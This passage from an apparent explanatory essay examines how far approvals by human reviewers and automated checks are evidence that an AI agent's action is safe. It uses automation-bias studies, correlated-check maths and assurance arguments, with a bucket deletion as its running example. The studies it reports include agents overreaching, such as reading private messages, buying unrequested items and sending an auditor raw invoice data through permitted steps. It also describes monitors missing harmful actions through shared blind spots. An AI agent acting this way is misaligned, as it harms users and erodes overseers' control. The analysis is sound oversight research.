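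*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) did include people who worked unaided. Participants judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Some also saw output from an AI fact-checker, and different groups saw different parts of it. The analysis focused on 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

When the fact-checker was wrong, people who saw its judgment with its reasoning or its confidence did significantly worse than unaided people. Showing the judgment alone had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. People who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did no worse than unaided people when the fact-checker was wrong (64.0% correct against 61.5%), and they did better when it was right (79.3% against 71.3%). In a later round, when participants had more practice, the evidence no longer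 helped, and showing the judgment with reasoning and confidence made them less accurate overall.

This is a problem for approval screens that show a pass with a risk score and a fluent explanation, because that combination resembles the one that misled people most. For the bucket deletion, a better screen would list the services the check searched and the dates the access log covered, so that a reviewer could notice that the log covers only 90 days.

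Other studies found weaker effects, or none. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 (9.6 among students). Making a diagnosis first may have limited the harm from wrong feedback, though the experiment didn't test this separately. In a study of breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI than one from a colleague. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work.

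A developer who guards a production database is more like those experts than like a paid participant. But approving is also the easiest option for a busy developer. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They made slightly fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves, and those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Refusing an agent's command often creates similar extra work, because the user then has to find another way to do the job.

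The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what a figure should include. Deleting a bucket that strangers depend on is an error of the second kind. Nothing in the command looks wrong, so a reviewer has to know what to ask to catch the error.

### Giving the reviewer something to check

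In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background oversee a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions and approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven overreaching ones. This group approved 46.1% of the seven.

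The difference between the groups may be due to chance, but people were no stricter even though the model's filtering had raised the share of bad actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%. An operator who relies on a person to catch bad actions among those a classifier escalates shouldn't assume that escalation alone makes the person more careful.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied what the reviewer sees. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file that it has built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and only the history of the file reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

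| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 |

The last column applies to people the calculation from the section on auto mode. By that measure, an approval based on the fullest screen was about twice as informative as one based on a short description. Most of the gain came from showing people the relevant facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be chance, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept people more alert than they would be on a working day with one dangerous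 command in hundreds.

All the stated consequences in this experiment were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could produce the automation bias they hoped to prevent, and they propose testing reviewers with deliberately wrong summaries. Until someone runs that test, putting a forecast of consequences above an "approve" button is risky unless the reviewer can open the records behind it.

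An operator can also measure how often its own reviewers miss bad actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad actions into the approval queue, recording how many the reviewers catch, and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. This works as long as the planted actions can't run.

### When several checks pass the same action

A developer who distrusts one check may add two more. If the checks' errors are independent, the evidence multiplies:

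odds of harm after all pass = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the first pass × likelihood ratio of the second × …

Suppose a deletion has a 20% chance of being harmful, and each check misses 10% of harmful deletions and passes every harmless one. Each independent pass then divides the odds of harm by ten.

Now suppose the checks share a blind spot. In 5% of harmful deletions, the victims are outside users who don't appear in any check's records, so these deletions pass every time. Each check misses about 5.3% of the remaining harmful deletions, independently of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 10%.

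| Checks passed | Risk if errors are independent | Risk with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.025% | 1.2% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 1.2% |

The second check helps in both cases, but with the blind spot, passes after that add almost no evidence. The first row is the same in both columns, so a developer can't find out which column applies by testing each check separately.

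Han gives a general formula for this. Let α be the chance that a check passes a particular harmful action. It is near 0 for obvious harms and 1 for those in a blind spot. If harmless actions always pass, then after k checks:

odds of harm = prior odds × average of αᵏ over all harmful actions

The average cannot fall below the share of harmful actions with an α of 1. In the example that share is 5%, so no number of passes can divide the odds by more than 20.

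Even partial blind spots can cause trouble. In one of Han's examples, half of a model's answers are wrong, each check misses 30% of wrong answers on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would expect 0.24% of the answers that pass all five to be wrong. The true figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. The errors that get past four checks are mostly ones that such checks are bad at catching, so a fifth pass adds little assurance.

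To measure how much the checks' misses overlap, a developer can run two checks on the same known harmful actions and count how often both miss. In the table's example, both would miss 1% if their errors were independent and 5.3% with the blind spot. Han shows that two verdicts per case are enough to estimate the correlation, but that finding the limit on what many checks can catch together takes far more verdicts. In a simulation with five verdicts per case, errors that the checks always missed looked almost the same as those they missed 97% of the time. Han bases these results on theory and synthetic data and hadn't yet tested them on real checks.

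Adding more checks can make a pass weaker evidence of safety if the checks also reject harmless actions. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then the checks have rejected nearly all the correct answers, but the few wrong answers that always pass remain.

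Han advises making the checks different by changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence. For the bucket, a second language model that reads the same inventory would also miss outside users, but a full year of access logs might reveal them. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly suggests having one supervisor assess whether an action is within the agent's permissions and another assess its consequences for other systems. It acknowledges that this requires computation, human effort and time.

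Showing a reviewer the classifier's verdict also makes the reviewer more likely to miss the same harmful actions as the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and a reviewer working alone misses 40%. Together they miss 6.8% if their errors are independent, but 11.9% if the reviewer half the time accepts a displayed pass without thinking. A system can avoid much of this increase by revealing the verdict only after the reviewer has recorded a decision.

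### An assurance argument for deleting storage

An assurance argument is a structured case that a system is safe enough, linking each claim to its evidence. Engineers use such arguments for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers have begun to write them too. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires evidence to reach a threshold of credibility, every step of reasoning to be deductive, and the argument's writers to search thoroughly for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. The writers record each defeater and how they dealt with it, and confidence in the argument should depend on how many they have eliminated and how serious those were.

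Suppose an agent deletes unused storage, and someone argues that one of its deletions is safe because it passed the simulation check. That argument is deductively valid only with the added premise that every action that passes is safe, and this premise is false for any check that has ever passed an unsafe action.

Here is a claim that the same pass could support, with invented numbers:

> The agent ranked twelve buckets and proposed deleting the one with the lowest risk score. The proposal passed the simulation check on the first attempt. In tests with the same agent, simulator and ranking, the check missed 3 of 150 deletions that would have broken one of the company's own services, and passed 90% of the harmless ones. About 5% of the agent's top-ranked proposals would break such a service, so after the pass, the risk that this deletion would break one is about 0.1%. The check provides no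 evidence about users outside the company.

The 0.1% comes from multiplying the odds of 5 to 95 by a likelihood ratio of 0.02/0.90. Three misses in 150 cases are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5.7%, which would put the risk at about 0.3%. Someone who disagrees with this claim can say which number is wrong, and can see that the claim covers only one of the two hazards.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log entry that shows an outside customer downloading an installer in March. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the simulator having no record of outside customers. In that case the deletion could still be harmless, but the pass is no reason to think so. Reviewers tend to ask for the first kind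 ("Do you know of anyone who uses it?"), and a "no" is weak evidence if nobody has looked.

The company's list of defeaters might look like this:

| Defeater | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The test deletions may not resemble the agent's real mistakes | Builds tests from past incidents and from deletions that the agent has proposed | Weaker, but still open |
| The agent chose this bucket because it scored best | Measures misses on buckets chosen in the same way | Resolved |
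| The deletion may have passed only after several blocks | Checks the log of attempts | Resolved |
| The simulator doesn't know about outside users | Reads a full year of access logs and asks the engineer who set up the bucket | Weaker, but still open |
| A stranger could register the bucket's name after the deletion | Deletes the files but keeps the empty bucket | Resolved |

One proposed summary of such a list is a Baconian probability, which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. The company has resolved three of five, so it would write 3|5. This is a useful reminder that two are open, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one. A company could also improve its score by listing defeaters that are easy to resolve. Naming the open defeaters and describing the harm each could allow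 would be more informative.

Some doubts will remain however long the company investigates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses Bloomfield and Rushby's categories of remaining doubt together with contextual doubt, which concerns conditions outside the developer's control. One way to manage contextual doubt is to monitor the system in use. The company could keep a copy of the files for another year, watch the empty bucket for failed requests, and restore the files if one arrives.

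The company then has to show only that it would notice if an outsider used the bucket and could repair the damage quickly, which is much easier to support than the claim that no outsider uses it. The company gives up part of the saving. A customer's software might also fail for a few hours, so a bucket that supplied hospital software would need a stricter argument.

### How much a clean test record can add

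Engineers often know more about a check than its latest test shows. They may have years of results from a similar check. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test's result, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible miss rate, which nobody really has.

Conservative Bayesian inference does not require engineers to specify a full prior. They state only the partial beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, applies the method to self-driving cars.

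Suppose engineers are 80% confident that a check misses at most 1% of harmful deletions, and they want to claim that it misses at most 5%. The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% at a miss rate of exactly 1% and the other 20% just above 5%. After n harmful test cases without a miss, their confidence in the claim is at least:

0.8 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ)

With 60 clean cases, this comes to 98%. If they had started with only 20% confidence, the same tests would bring them to 75%. If they had been 80% confident only that the rate was below the 5% limit, no number of clean tests would raise that confidence, because the least favourable prior would put both possibilities so close to 5% that the tests could never tell them apart. The method is harsh, but it shows how much of the final confidence came from testing rather than from the engineers' prior beliefs.

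The formula assumes that the test cases are independent, but sixty variations on one deletion are not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to tests in which one failure can change the chance of another.

Agents also change more often than most safety-critical software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to reuse evidence from before a change, some of which assume the new version is an improvement. That assumption may not hold for an agent's check, because upgrading the agent can raise the miss rate. The paper also describes staged deployment, in which a record of safe operation supports wider use. A storage agent might start with buckets whose files the company can restore, and move on to others only after enough time has passed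 for complaints to arrive.

### Lower risk without certifying any action

A defender of simulation checks could accept all of this and reply that it sets the wrong standard. On this view, a company that deploys an agent has to show that the agent with the check causes less harm than whatever would happen otherwise, not that each action is safe. A check that misses many unsafe actions can still meet that standard.

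The numbers support this reply. Of 1,000 dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's study, the testers would let through 864 and the classifier would let through 110. If those commands are equally harmful, replacing such reviewers with the classifier reduces the harm unless the agent then proposes nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so those users would have to become much more reckless to cancel out the benefit.

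Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

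Hossain and colleagues, who have no commercial stake in the results, tested a monitor that could block an agent's actions without human approval. It cut the runs in which unsafe actions took effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The monitor had a complete record of every step, which real systems may lack.

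The reply is a sound argument for deployment because it is a claim about averages and doesn't assume that any particular pass is reliable. It can't justify a particular deletion, because the same average includes commands that hardly needed checking and commands that are still dangerous after they pass. A manager who approves deleting a production database because "the classifier beats human review" is relying on an argument that supports only deployment.

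The realistic alternative to the check also depends on the stakes. For a routine command, the alternative is habitual approval, and nearly any competent check is better than that. Before an irreversible change to a production system, a company can wait or pay an expert to spend an hour reviewing it. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Judging by the testers' 6 in 116, one more permission prompt would probably not be much of a review. The expert should see the agent's original instructions and the evidence before the check's verdict, and should look for at least one fact that the check didn't have.
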